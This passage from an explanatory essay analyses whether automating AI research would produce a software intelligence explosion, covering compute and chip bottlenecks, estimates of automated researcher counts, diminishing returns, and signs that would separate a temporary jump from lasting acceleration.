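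That figure doesn't seem unreasonable, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But nobody knows how much of that growth came from better models, and investors finance much of the companies' spending based on expectations. Chip prices would also rise if every company tried to buy more at once, so the money would buy less compute.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors together with the wider economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. This result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation spreads quickly enough. Because other sectors also contribute, this growth is less vulnerable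 to a shortage of chips than a software intelligence explosion, which depends on software research alone.

Adding hardware is also slower. A new chip factory takes years to build, and Ord notes that developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. New hardware could therefore do little to relieve a shortage within a year and a half. One company could get more chips sooner by outbidding others for existing ones or by reassigning chips that serve its own customers, but neither would add to the world's supply.

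### A large jump or a lasting acceleration

Automating research could make AI progress much faster without starting a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) write that the outcome depends on the initial speedup, the returns to further research and how far efficiency is from its limits. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

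The initial increase in labor could be very large. Chan and colleagues divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses for a day's worth of research. That gives about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. Running 20 million AI researchers would take all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. The estimate also assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models.

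A jump of this kind can fade quickly if limited compute then keeps research effort from growing. Suppose automation makes progress ten times as fast overnight, but research effort stays constant after that. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in the 17-month calculation, the pace would return to today's level after about six months, when efficiency would have risen tenfold. The first full year would bring about 19 months of progress at the old pace. Compressing three years of progress into one would take either a far larger jump or research effort that kept growing.

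Progress would be faster if the company kept adding chips. If labor is abundant and labor and raw compute are complements, research effort would grow at the same rate as experimental compute. If that rate were 3.3-fold a year, like the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, and r were 1.39, efficiency would eventually grow about fivefold a year, slightly below the current rate that Chan and colleagues assume. Automation would leave AI permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but it would not make progress permanently faster. The fivefold estimate would be too high if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs.

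Progress can also come in spurts when AI systems are good at improving only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two calculations that are both necessary. If each takes half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until the other calculation becomes more efficient too. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

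A temporary spurt in progress could look like the start of an explosion for some time. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 and then to 30 percent, progress would clearly be accelerating, but Ord shows that it would not lead to a singularity even if that pattern continued forever. METR's estimate that the pace doubled at Anthropic is even harder to interpret, because people still direct the research and the company can keep buying chips. A clearer sign of lasting acceleration would be efficiency doubling in less and less time after AI systems had taken over the research, while the company's stock of chips and the size of its largest training runs stayed the same.
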